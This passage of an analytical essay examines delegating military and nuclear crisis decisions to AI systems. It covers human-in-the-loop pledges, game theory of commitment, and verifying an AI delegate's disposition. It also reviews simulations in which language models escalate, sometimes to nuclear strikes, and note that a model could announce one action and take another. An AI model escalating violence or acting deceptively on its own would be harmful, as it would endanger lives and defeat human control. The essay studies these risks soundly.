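The two writers added safeguards about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In manual mode, the system would only speed up warning and remind the president of choices made in calmer times. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch. Several algorithms of different design would have to produce the same assessment, and a person would step in if their assessments differed. The current arrangement is hardly reassuring either, since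 a president would have less than ten minutes to decide and presidents do not take part in the regular exercises.

Switching to automatic only in a crisis would avoid years of exposure to false alarms, but it would put the system in charge when forces on both sides were on alert and behaving unusually. The agreement rule also depends on the algorithms making unrelated mistakes. If each of three algorithms misreads one false warning in a hundred and their errors are unrelated, all three will misread the same one once in a million false warnings. If one error in ten comes from a flaw they share, such as the same gap in their simulated training data, all three will be wrong about once in a thousand.

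A state does not have to retaliate quickly if its weapons can survive an attack. Horowitz made this argument to Field in 2019, and Depp and Scharre likewise recommend strengthening the forces that would survive instead of automating the launch. Lowther and McGiffin had already objected that this option means accepting many American deaths before responding. But automatic retaliation would not stop the incoming missiles either. It saves lives only if the certainty of retaliation prevents the attack, and submarines that survive can provide much of that certainty while leaving people time to think.

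The answer is weaker for a state whose forces might not survive. Horowitz expects such states to be more willing to take dangerous risks with AI. He doubts that AI will soon expose missile submarines, because tracking them would take huge numbers of sensors and underwater communication is difficult. He also suggests that faster detection could give decision-makers back some time, much as Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode would. Lowther and McGiffin write that AI "is no panacea" and that their main concern is shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chooses.

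### Whether the people in charge really decide

Keeping a person formally in charge achieves little if that person approves whatever the machine recommends. This could even be the worst arrangement, because the machine would in effect make the decisions without adversaries knowing it, which adds risk without deterring anyone.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they did believe it, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that had never existed. Depp and Scharre note that American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, one of them British, with people in the loop both times.

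Newer evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

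In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public did so 9.0 per cent of the time. The rates were about 8 and 18 per cent when counting only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas testing made little difference to the public.

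Both groups rejected good advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of the trials. Some of this may be confidence in their first answer. In a crisis, such stubbornness would protect against false alarms, but it could also lead officials to dismiss a real warning. Suppose a machine wrongly recommends war in 2 per cent of crises. If officials follow 8 per cent of its bad advice, the risk falls to about 0.16 per cent, well within the 0.4 per cent limit. If they follow 18 per cent, it is about 0.36 per cent, barely within the limit. These rates come from trials with pictures of aircraft, so they only illustrate how much deference matters.

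Keeping people in charge will not always be the safer choice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The experiment has other limits. Cadets are not senior officers, nobody's life depended on the answers, and the design could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. Orders can also require even a careful officer to trust a system more than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues mention reports that American forces used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to get targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. An officer with thousands of targets to approve may have little chance to judge each one well.

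### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain made a similar promise that year, and France joined both in a statement on human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

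Russia has made no similar pledge, and Horowitz lists only the other four countries as having made one. Depp and Scharre report that Russian officials described the Perimeter system as "improved" in 2018. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle. Perimeter reportedly passes authority to an officer, so the lack of a pledge does not mean that Russia has handed launch decisions to AI.

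The existing promises leave much unsettled. Depp and Scharre ask whether the American policy would let an official pass an algorithm's recommendation to attack straight to the president, or require the official to examine the data first. They also want the United States to rule out dead-hand systems explicitly. A law would be harder for a later administration to drop than a policy. They point to a bill, introduced in Congress in 2023, that would deny funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control".

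Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement the same year. It sees AI in nuclear forces as an area where governments may still be able to cooperate. But according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, in the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru, no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 United Nations resolution calling for exclusively human control of nuclear command.

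Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in September 2026, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had begun a dialogue on AI and were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such a channel could help officials check whether an apparent attack was an accident, provided they still had the authority and time to act on the answer.

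After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". This is much broader than the 2024 understanding, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, which operations it has in mind, or how much human involvement it means. Taken literally, Bessent's words would rule out an AI delegate that carried out a military response alone, even in a conventional crisis, but not one whose recommendations an official approved without much thought.

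## Whether a rival can see the disposition and the state cannot undo it

A delegate's disposition can influence a rival only if the rival knows what it is and believes the delegate will still be in charge, and unchanged, when the crisis comes. Sceptics of delegation focus their objections on these two conditions. Economists and political scientists have studied both for human agents, and software makes some of the difficulties in meeting them worse.

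### A secret change of instructions

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which players act through delegates and everyone knows what each delegate's contract rewards. They showed that any outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse can become the only equilibrium of the game between the delegates.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) examines how far delegation still works as a commitment when the contract is secret. In the standard case, secret delegation leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. (A Nash equilibrium is a combination of plans in which no player gains by changing its own plan alone.) The rival cannot react to a contract it cannot see, so the principal may as well write the contract that serves it best given the rival's plan, and the rival knows this.

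In the territory example, suppose the government announces that its AI delegate will fight any challenge. The night before a possible crisis, an official can rewrite the instruction so that the delegate will concede, without the rival noticing. The table gives the government's payoffs.

| Instruction | Rival holds back | Rival challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Left at "fight" | 0 | −100 |
| Secretly changed to "concede" | 0 | −40 |

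Changing the instruction doesn't affect the government's payoff if the rival holds back, and raises it by 60 if the rival issues a challenge. If the government sees even a 1 per cent chance of a challenge, the change raises its expected payoff by 0.6. A rival that follows this reasoning expects the change and issues the challenge. If the government was honest and left the instruction alone, the two sides fight.

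Even a modest chance of detection can deter the government from rewriting the instruction. Suppose the rival believes the announcement unless it detects a change, in which case it challenges. If the government sees a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken challenge, it does better to leave the instruction alone once the chance of detection is above about 1.5 per cent. If the chance of a mistaken challenge is 10 per cent, that threshold rises to about 17 per cent. So the rival needs only occasional glimpses of the system in quiet times, but better intelligence when a mistaken challenge is likely, which is also when the government most wants secrecy. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, likewise found that unobserved delegation can help, with a benefit that depends on the probability of observation, whether the players meet repeatedly, and whether the principal gives the delegate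 incentives or instructions.

Katz's negative result also has exceptions. It assumes, among other things, that everyone knows of a contract that solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as motivation and risk sharing. Where no such contract exists, terms the principal included only to deal with those problems can commit the agent as a side effect. An AI system needs no motivating, but something similar could happen if a government used one model across many departments. A disposition that developers had trained into the model for everyday reasons would be awkward to remove for one crisis, because the change might make the model worse at its other work. A rival would then have some reason to expect the disposition to stay.

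Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, consider a rival who can see that the other side has hired a delegate but cannot read the contract. In their example, two players split $6. The first offers the second either $1 or $5, and if the second refuses, both get nothing. Without delegates, the first player offers $1 and the second accepts.

Now suppose the second player can hire an agent at a total cost of, say, $1. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing the low offer, while a weak one rewards the agent for accepting anything. The first player sees the agent but not the contract. With a weak agent, the second player would have nothing left after the fee, compared with $1 without an agent. The first player can therefore conclude that the agent is tough, and offers $5. The first player doesn't need to be certain, because the high offer is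 still better for them as long as the chance of a weak contract is below one in five.

This inference is less reliable for AI, because governments have many other reasons to adopt it. If the agent in the example also did office work worth $2, even a weak one would be worth hiring, and the first player could infer nothing from its presence. The argument also assumes that the second player doesn't rewrite the contract afterwards. Koçkesen and Ok limit their conclusion to cases where renegotiation is costly or restricted.

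### When the rival's view is slightly blurred

A rival's intelligence service would more often have a mostly accurate picture of the delegate than no picture at all. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight chance of the rival misreading a commitment can remove the whole advantage of committing first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a game close to Bagwell's example. The leader moves first and is either firm or soft, and the follower then yields or resists. These names are for convenience, since the game comes from competition between two companies. The first figure in each pair is the leader's payoff in German marks.

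| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is firm | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is soft | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, it yields to a firm leader and resists a soft one. The leader therefore chooses to be firm and gets a payoff of 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Suppose instead that the follower's report of the leader's move is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is sure that the leader will be firm, it treats a report of softness as an error and yields anyway. But then the leader could be soft and get a payoff of 6.40, so the follower cannot be sure that the leader will be firm. In the only equilibrium without randomising, the leader is soft and the follower resists regardless of the report. The same reasoning applies to a government whose hawkish delegate is so well established that its rival would dismiss any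 report of a change.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out equilibria where players randomise. There is always one close to the original outcome when the error is small. In Huck and Müller's game with 1 per cent error, the leader is firm 99 per cent of the time. The follower yields to a report of firmness, and after a report of softness it yields about half the time. This occasional resistance is just enough to stop the leader from gaining by being soft. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78, and still about 4.60 with 10 per cent error, so almost all of the advantage survives.

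Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 economics students in Berlin, who played five rounds against changing opponents. In the noisy versions, each leader drew a numbered chip that determined whether the follower received a true or false report.

| Chance of a false report | Firm leaders, first round | Firm leaders, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
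| 10 per cent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In an additional session with ten rounds and 10 per cent error, the number of firm leaders rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly believed the reports they received, and across the noisy games they resisted after a report of firmness in only 16 of 212 cases. This is good evidence against the idea that a little noise ruins commitment in practice. But the players had several rounds to learn, and most leaders did not try to commit in the first round with 10 per cent error. States in a serious crisis may get only one round. The theory is also unsettled. Schlag (2001) found that almost all of a wide range of learning processes still allow the outcome where moving first brings no advantage.

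In the experiment, the errors came from an honest draw of chips, but a government can influence what its rival sees. A rival that suspects deception needs much better evidence to be convinced. In the territory example, the rival holds back if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 40 per cent. Suppose its intelligence correctly identifies real and fake hawks nine times out of ten, and a real hawk always fights. If the rival initially thinks half of such announcements are true, a report of a real hawk raises its estimate of the chance of a fight to 90 per cent. If it initially thinks only 5 per cent are true, the same report raises the estimate to about 32 per cent, so the rival challenges.

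Observing the disposition also costs the rival something. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader, the results are the same as if it could not observe at all. A follower that is already sure what the leader did will not pay to check, and a leader that expects no check has no reason to stay committed. Intelligence services already watch their adversaries for many reasons, which covers some of the cost, but inspecting a particular AI system in detail would be a separate and expensive job.

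### Taking the power back

Even if a rival could see the AI's disposition perfectly, delegation would not help if the rival could also see that the government was free to undo it. McCallum objected that contracts for central bankers only move the commitment problem, and his objection applies to any delegate. A promise not to interfere with the delegate replaces the promise not to back down, and the government needs a separate way to make that new promise credible.

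*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains why a contract has no effect on a rival if it can be freely renegotiated. A contract changes a rival's behaviour by making the agent respond to some situation in a way that lowers the principal and agent's combined payoff, so that the rival avoids that situation. If the situation arises anyway, the principal and the agent can both do better by cancelling the contract and sharing the gain. The rival foresees this, so the contract does not change its behaviour.

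They then look for obstacles that would keep the contract in force. In their main case, one party cannot see what the rival has done. When the other party proposes new terms, the uninformed party cannot tell a real emergency from an attempt to pay less, so it refuses. This suspicion is enough to preserve the commitment in their bargaining example, but it achieves nothing in another of their games. They also describe a 1988 model by the economist Mathias Dewatripont, in which a firm signs a contract with a labour union to keep a competitor out of its market. The firm later learns something the union does not know, which hampers renegotiation, so the contract can still deter the competitor.

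In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied contracts that principals announce publicly and can then change in secret, similar to a published AI instruction. They found that the announcement sometimes keeps its effect, depending on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on how the opponent's actions directly affect each principal.

All of these obstacles arise because someone else has to agree to the change. A human agent or a union can reject new terms, but an AI system has no contract to defend, and the official who controls it can rewrite it alone. A state that wanted such an obstacle would have to create one, for instance by requiring the consent of a legislative committee that did not see the crisis intelligence. The committee might refuse because it suspected the leader of losing nerve, but it might also refuse when the leader had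 discovered that the alarm was false.

Replacing a delegate may also be possible but costly, a case that the economist Henrik Jensen studied for central banks in 1997. In Barro and Gordon's simple model of inflation, if the public expects the banker to set inflation at *b*, a government that dismisses the banker and sets inflation at 1 gains ½(1 − *b*)². The banker is safe only if dismissal costs the government at least that much, so with a dismissal cost of *F*, the lowest credible inflation is 1 − √(2*F*). With no cost it is 1, as if there were no banker. Even a small cost helps, since a cost of 0.02 lowers it to 0.8. A cost of 0.125 lowers it to 0.5, and a cost of 0.5 lowers it to zero.

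A decision between fighting and conceding has no such middle ground. Once the rival in the territory example has challenged, overriding the hawk saves the government 60. The government would still override it if the penalty for doing so were 50, so that penalty wouldn't deter the rival. With a penalty of 70, the government would let the hawk fight. A rival that doesn't know how much the penalty matters to the leaders would be deferred only by its estimate of the odds, and would hold back if it thought the chance of a penalty above 60 was more than 40 per cent. If war would lose the government 10,000 instead of 100, the penalty has to exceed 9,960, which is far more than any political embarrassment. Laws and reputations might therefore stop leaders from overriding a delegate in a minor confrontation, but in a nuclear one the leaders would have to be physically unable to intervene, or the rival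 unsure whether they could do so in time.

### Advisers whom the leader can dismiss

Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, shows that a hawkish appointee can deter a rival even though the leader is free to ignore her. An American defence secretary, for example, has no independent authority, and the president can dismiss one at will. But the appointee knows things that the leader does not, so it is often in the leader's interest to listen.

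In Malis's model, a foreign government decides whether to challenge. If it does, the leader has to fight or concede, and fighting is in the national interest half the time. The leader has a private hint about which is better, and it is right more often than not. The adviser knows which is better but may be a committed hawk who recommends fighting regardless. If she recommends fighting and the leader's hint favors conceding, the leader has to judge whether the hint is wrong or the adviser is biased. The table, calculated from Malis's assumptions, shows how far a leader who shares the voters' aims would follow her advice.

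| How often the leader's own hint is right | Largest chance of a committed hawk at which the leader still follows her | Resulting chance of a fight after a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 83% |
| 80% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 11% | 56% |

With an unbiased adviser, the chance of a fight would be 50 per cent in every row. The hawkish adviser therefore adds most to deterrence when the leader knows least. Malis concludes that experienced leaders have less use for biased advisers, because nobody would believe they would follow the advice.

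This works only with a moderate leader, who wants to fight when it serves the country. An extreme dove ignores the advice and always concedes, so Malis adds a second mechanism, which he calls the fire alarm. An adviser with little loyalty to the leader may resign in protest. Voters take the resignation seriously because an adviser gives up less by leaving a leader who does not listen. James Mattis resigned as defence secretary when Donald Trump decided to withdraw from Syria. William Perry stayed on after losing an argument with Bill Clinton about enlarging NATO, because he thought Clinton had given him a fair hearing. If an extreme dove cares enough about re-election, the threat of a resignation can make him fight.

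Every gain in deterrence has a price, however. The next table compares each kind of adviser with one who is loyal and unbiased.

| Adviser | Deterrence | How well crisis decisions serve voters | Voters' ability to tell moderate leaders from extreme ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish, with a leader from a dovish party | Better | Worse | Better |
| Hawkish, with a leader from a hawkish party | Better | Worse | Worse |
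| Independent, with a leader from a dovish party | Better | Better | Worse |
| Independent, with a leader from a hawkish party | Worse | Better | Worse |

A hawkish adviser makes the leader fight in some cases where an informed leader would have conceded. An independent adviser restrains an extremely hawkish leader, which serves voters but weakens deterrence. When the leader is extremely dovish, an independent adviser serves voters and strengthens deterrence, but the leader then behaves like a moderate, so voters find it harder to recognise him as a dove. Malis finds that leaders of either party will choose a hawkish adviser if they care enough about deterrence.

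He compared these predictions with appointments of defence ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021, using party manifestos to classify parties as hawkish or dovish. Leaders from dovish parties had a minister from a hawkish party in 24 per cent of their years in office, while leaders from hawkish parties had one from a dovish party in 9 per cent. Dovish leaders also chose more ministers without a party (19 against 6 per cent) and fewer from their own party (41 against 64 per cent). Both relied more on their own party when they faced re-election within two years. In the United States, Democratic presidents had a Republican defence secretary for 17 of their 37 years in office between 1947 and 2024, while Republican presidents never had a Democratic one in their 40 years.

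These patterns fit the model but do not show that hawkish ministers deterred anyone. In many of the countries, coalition parties bargain over ministries, although Malis found similar patterns in presidential and parliamentary systems. He also explains that a direct test is difficult because a leader who sees a dangerous world may appoint a hawk for that reason. Hawks would then serve in more crises even if they prevented some.

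An AI adviser could satisfy Malis's main condition better than a person if it processed far more intelligence than the leader could. A rival might then expect the leader to follow a system with a known hawkish leaning. But the leader could also consult a second system without that leaning, which would be like moving from the top row of the first table to the bottom row or beyond. To keep the hawkish system influential, the government would have to go without a second opinion, and a rival would have trouble believing that it had done so.

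The fire alarm also works differently with an AI adviser, which cannot resign and gives up no career by dissenting. A law could require the government to send the system's recommendation to the legislature after a crisis, so that voters would learn when a leader had rejected it. But voters would have to decide whether to trust the system's judgement without the evidence a human adviser provides by leaving a powerful job.

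### A rival that acts before the replacement

It can be dangerous if the delegate can be replaced. A rival that is content with the present delegate may expect a tougher one to take over and reopen whatever the two sides have agreed. If a decisive war would settle the dispute permanently, the rival may prefer to fight now, even though it knows the present delegate wants peace.

Suppose a disputed territory yields 1 this year and 1 next year. A mild delegate lets the rival have 0.5 each year, while a hawk would leave it only 0.1. If the rival attacks this year, it has an even chance of taking both years' yield but loses 0.2 by fighting, so war is worth 0.8 to it. Peace is worth 1 if the mild delegate stays and 0.6 if the hawk takes over next year. The rival therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of a hawk taking over is above 50 per cent. The mild delegate could prevent this by conceding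 up to 0.2 more this year, but the extra concession might bring the hawk to power.

With human leaders, the risk of a change in disposition comes mostly at elections and successions. A government could replace an AI delegate on any day, and software suppliers retire old versions every few months. Each announced upgrade would give the rival a deadline for acting, unless it trusted the new version to have the same disposition. If the rival expected a dove to replace a hawk, it would have a reason to wait instead.

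### Perimeter, a deterrent that the Soviet Union kept secret

The Soviet Perimeter system is the closest historical case, and it satisfied neither condition well. By most accounts, it entered service in the mid-1980s. Once leaders switched it on in a crisis, it would monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles.

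The Soviet government did not announce the system, and it became widely known in the West only in the early 1990s. It was therefore largely useless as a commitment device against the United States for the rest of the Cold War. A better explanation is that it was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who knew about it despite the secrecy. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow anyway had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

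Even if Perimeter had been public, an American planner could not have been sure that it would retaliate. Soviet leaders had to switch it on and could presumably switch it off while they were alive, and the officers at the end of the chain might have refused to launch. Outsiders still cannot check whether the Russian system is active or how much of it is automatic. These uncertainties matter little for nuclear retaliation, where even a small chance of a reply deters, but they would matter a great deal for a delegate that was supposed to make a rival expect a fight over a small piece of territory.

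### What a rival would have to verify about an AI delegate

A rival facing an AI delegate would want to know which model it was, what instructions it had, whether it was switched on, whether it was connected to the forces it was supposed to direct, and whether anybody could stop it. If the rival is 90 per cent sure of each of these five things, and its doubts are unrelated, it is about 59 per cent sure of them all. At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to about 33 per cent, below the 40 per cent needed in the territory example.

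Ordinary intelligence methods would not settle these questions. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone or a command centre looks the same whether a person or a program makes the decisions. A government could publish a digital fingerprint of the model and its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Inspectors could later use it to confirm that a file was the one announced, but not that the file was running. The government could show them the hawkish model and connect something else to the weapons after they left. Special chips can report which program they are running, but the rival would have to trust the chips and know that no other computers were involved.

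Inspecting the right file would still not reveal the disposition by itself. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AI systems could make credible commitments to each other. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that others would be able to read the designs of advanced systems, but current systems are produced by large-scale training and are hard to interpret. Leskelä suggests that they could even be worse than people at appearing trustworthy, because people's shared evolutionary history adapted them to judging one another. A rival that can explain a system's past decisions may also be unable to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation. Even a system that made itself fully readable might have arranged something in its surroundings beforehand that would change the outcome.

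Leskelä proposes an arbitrator, an AI system that several parties build together so that none can secretly bias it. It would check whether commitments were sincere but would not punish anyone. It might have to be enormously more capable than the systems it checked, since researchers still cannot explain most of the behaviour of a small worm, *C. elegans*, despite having mapped its 302 neurons. Leskelä also describes chains of trust, where two parties that cannot read each other both rely on a third. For states, this might be a neutral country whose inspectors both governments accept. If each side were 80 per cent confident in its link to the inspectors and the links could fail independently, the chain would be 64 per cent reliable.

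Testing the delegate's behaviour is more practical than reading its internal workings. Suppose inspectors choose 20 crisis scenarios at random and the delegate fights in all of them. They can then be 95 per cent confident that it would fight in at least 86 per cent of such scenarios, which is far more than the territory example requires. The result applies only to the copy they tested and the kinds of scenario they thought of.

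Giving the rival its own copy of the delegate would be more convincing but also riskier. Suppose the delegate mistakenly concedes in one scenario out of a thousand. An inspector who runs 20 tests has a 98 per cent chance of missing this. A rival with a copy can run 5,000 simulated crises overnight and has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in which the delegate concedes, which it can then try to recreate in reality. The rival could also learn how far it can go without provoking a response.

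A government could limit the damage by letting inspectors run a fixed number of tests on government premises, without taking the model away. It would also have to keep the tested version in service, since every later repair would make the results less informative. If it found faults in a system that controlled weapons, it would have to either leave them in place or correct them and ask the rival to repeat the inspection.

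The difficulty also depends on the disposition. A state with a hawk has to convince its rival that one system will act when challenged, whereas a state with a dove has to convince its rival that no other system or officer will attack instead, and checking that would require access to far more of the state's forces. A state with a hawk has an interest in being inspected, but its rival may refuse. If the rival expects the government to back down when the threat goes unnoticed, it can try to escape the threat by not inspecting the system.

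## Whether AI systems keep a fixed disposition under pressure

A rival could inspect an AI delegate thoroughly, be sure that nobody could remove it, and still not know what it would do in a crisis. The delegate may never have had the disposition its developers intended. It may have that disposition in some situations but lose it when the wording of its instructions or the state of the crisis changes. The disposition may also change when developers replace the model with a newer version.

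In the territory example, a delegate that is wrongly believed to be hawkish deters the rival only until the rival tests it. If the delegate is hawkish only in some situations, the rival can look for a kind of challenge that it lets pass. After an update, what the rival and the government knew about the old version may not be true of the new one.

Researchers have found signs of all three problems in simulated crises and questionnaires. But none of the studies discussed here trained a model to a chosen degree of toughness and then tested it in a crisis, so the evidence on the proposal is indirect.

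### Assigned personalities

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one of the early tests, had copies of one model play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. In a scenario that began without a conflict, the average score was about 21 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 5 for Claude 2.0. Scores sometimes jumped suddenly, and the researchers could not easily predict when. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback chose the most severe actions much more often than the other models. This suggests that even training not aimed at war affects how aggressive a model is.

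*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether describing a personality would have a similar effect. The researchers had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game. The researchers described every member of some simulated teams as a "strict pacifist" and every member of others as an "aggressive sociopath". This made no statistically significant difference to any model's decisions.

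A government that wrote "you are a hawk" into such a model's instructions might therefore not have made it hawkish at all. The test differed a little from that case, though, because one model wrote a whole team's discussion and then its decisions, so the personalities belonged to characters it was writing. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told the model that they should.

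A 2026 simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, using newer models, also suggests that an assigned character matters less than the choice of model. Payne gave one country's leader a cautious, deliberative profile and the other's an unpredictable one with a high tolerance for risk. Each model played both leaders, and Payne reports that its style persisted in both roles, though he does not give separate figures for each. The profiles did affect how the models explained themselves. Gemini, for instance, described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

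### The leanings that models come with

If a description has little effect, a government could choose a model that already leans the way it wants. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) measured such leanings in seven models. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers then swapped in different countries to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers.

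The models differed most on escalation, the only one of the four subjects where their differences were statistically significant. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most readily, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the mildest. Off-the-shelf models therefore have different leanings, and a government could choose among them.

The leanings also depended on which country the model was advising. When the choice was whether to use force, Qwen2, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. The same model could therefore act differently for two governments, and a rival testing its own copy would have to use the right country names to get accurate results. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain the pattern.

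Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices also depended on the options it was given. It often chose force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose to threaten force when the researchers added that option. An official could therefore ruin a commitment device without changing the model, because adding "issue a warning" to the options might turn a system that fights into one that only threatens to. Some models also refused to answer, at a rate of up to about 4 per cent. In a crisis, a refusal would return the decision to the government.

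Jensen and colleagues asked each question separately, so they measured models' initial dispositions but did not test whether those dispositions hold as a crisis develops. They tested only in English, and they stress that their questions have no correct answers.

### Changing a leaning by instruction or training

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that a short instruction could make a model escalate much less. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B, which they expected to escalate readily because its developers had given it little safety training. They made one change at a time and ran each version ten times.

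| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | just under 6 | 8% |
| Ask the model to plan how to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Remove nearly all randomness from its answers | 3.33 | 48% |

The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Asking for specific reasoning before each decision may work better than describing a character, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

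Reducing the randomness would be useful for a commitment device even if the average score stayed the same. Scores originally ranged from about 1 to 12, but with almost no randomness they ranged from about 1 to 5, so a rival could predict the second version much better. The average probably fell because the most violent actions were among the model's less likely choices. If so, the same change might make a hawkish model more violent.

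The situation still got worse over time with the instruction. The score reached 6.5 on the last day, more than twice its average for the game. Without the instruction, it reached 11.1. The instruction reduced the score by 57 per cent over the whole game but by only about 42 per cent on the last day. A dovish instruction that weakens as a crisis gets worse would be least effective when a frightened rival most needed reassurance.

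Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature, because users can control the tendency to escalate. They make a good case that this tendency is adjustable, at least in one small model. But if fewer than 50 extra words can cut escalation by more than half, a nervous official could soften a hawkish model just as quickly. Elbaum and Panter tested only changes meant to make the model milder, so it remains unclear whether a short instruction can make a model reliably hawkish.

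Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the president told some of the simulated teams to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order of priority. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often with these instructions than without them, possibly because it gave more weight to the first two aims. A general instruction to an AI handling a crisis would probably contain several such aims, and whoever wrote it could not be sure which one the AI would put first.

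Training might make a disposition more stable. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses "escalation" to mean passing a decision to a person instead of making it alone, and studies when models do this. Models differed widely, and neither their size nor their design predicted their behavior. Training them on examples of good decisions improved their choices, and the improvement carried over to new subjects, new wording and different costs of error. This is some evidence that a trained disposition can survive rewording, although the tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions. Whether a system refers decisions to people also matters for crisis delegation, because referring hard cases back to the government returns the choice between fighting and conceding to the people who would concede.

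Lamparth and colleagues are more doubtful about training. They write that it makes some choices more likely but guarantees none, and that methods for proving how a system will behave work only on much smaller, specialised systems. A high probability that the system behaves as intended would be enough in the territory example, because the rival holds back once the chance of a fight is above 40 per cent, but not for a nuclear delegate that must almost never attack by mistake.

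### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The most detailed test of recent models is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

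Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A score of 0 meant returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, 100 was all-out conventional war, 450 was a limited nuclear strike and 850 was a threat to destroy cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

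The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

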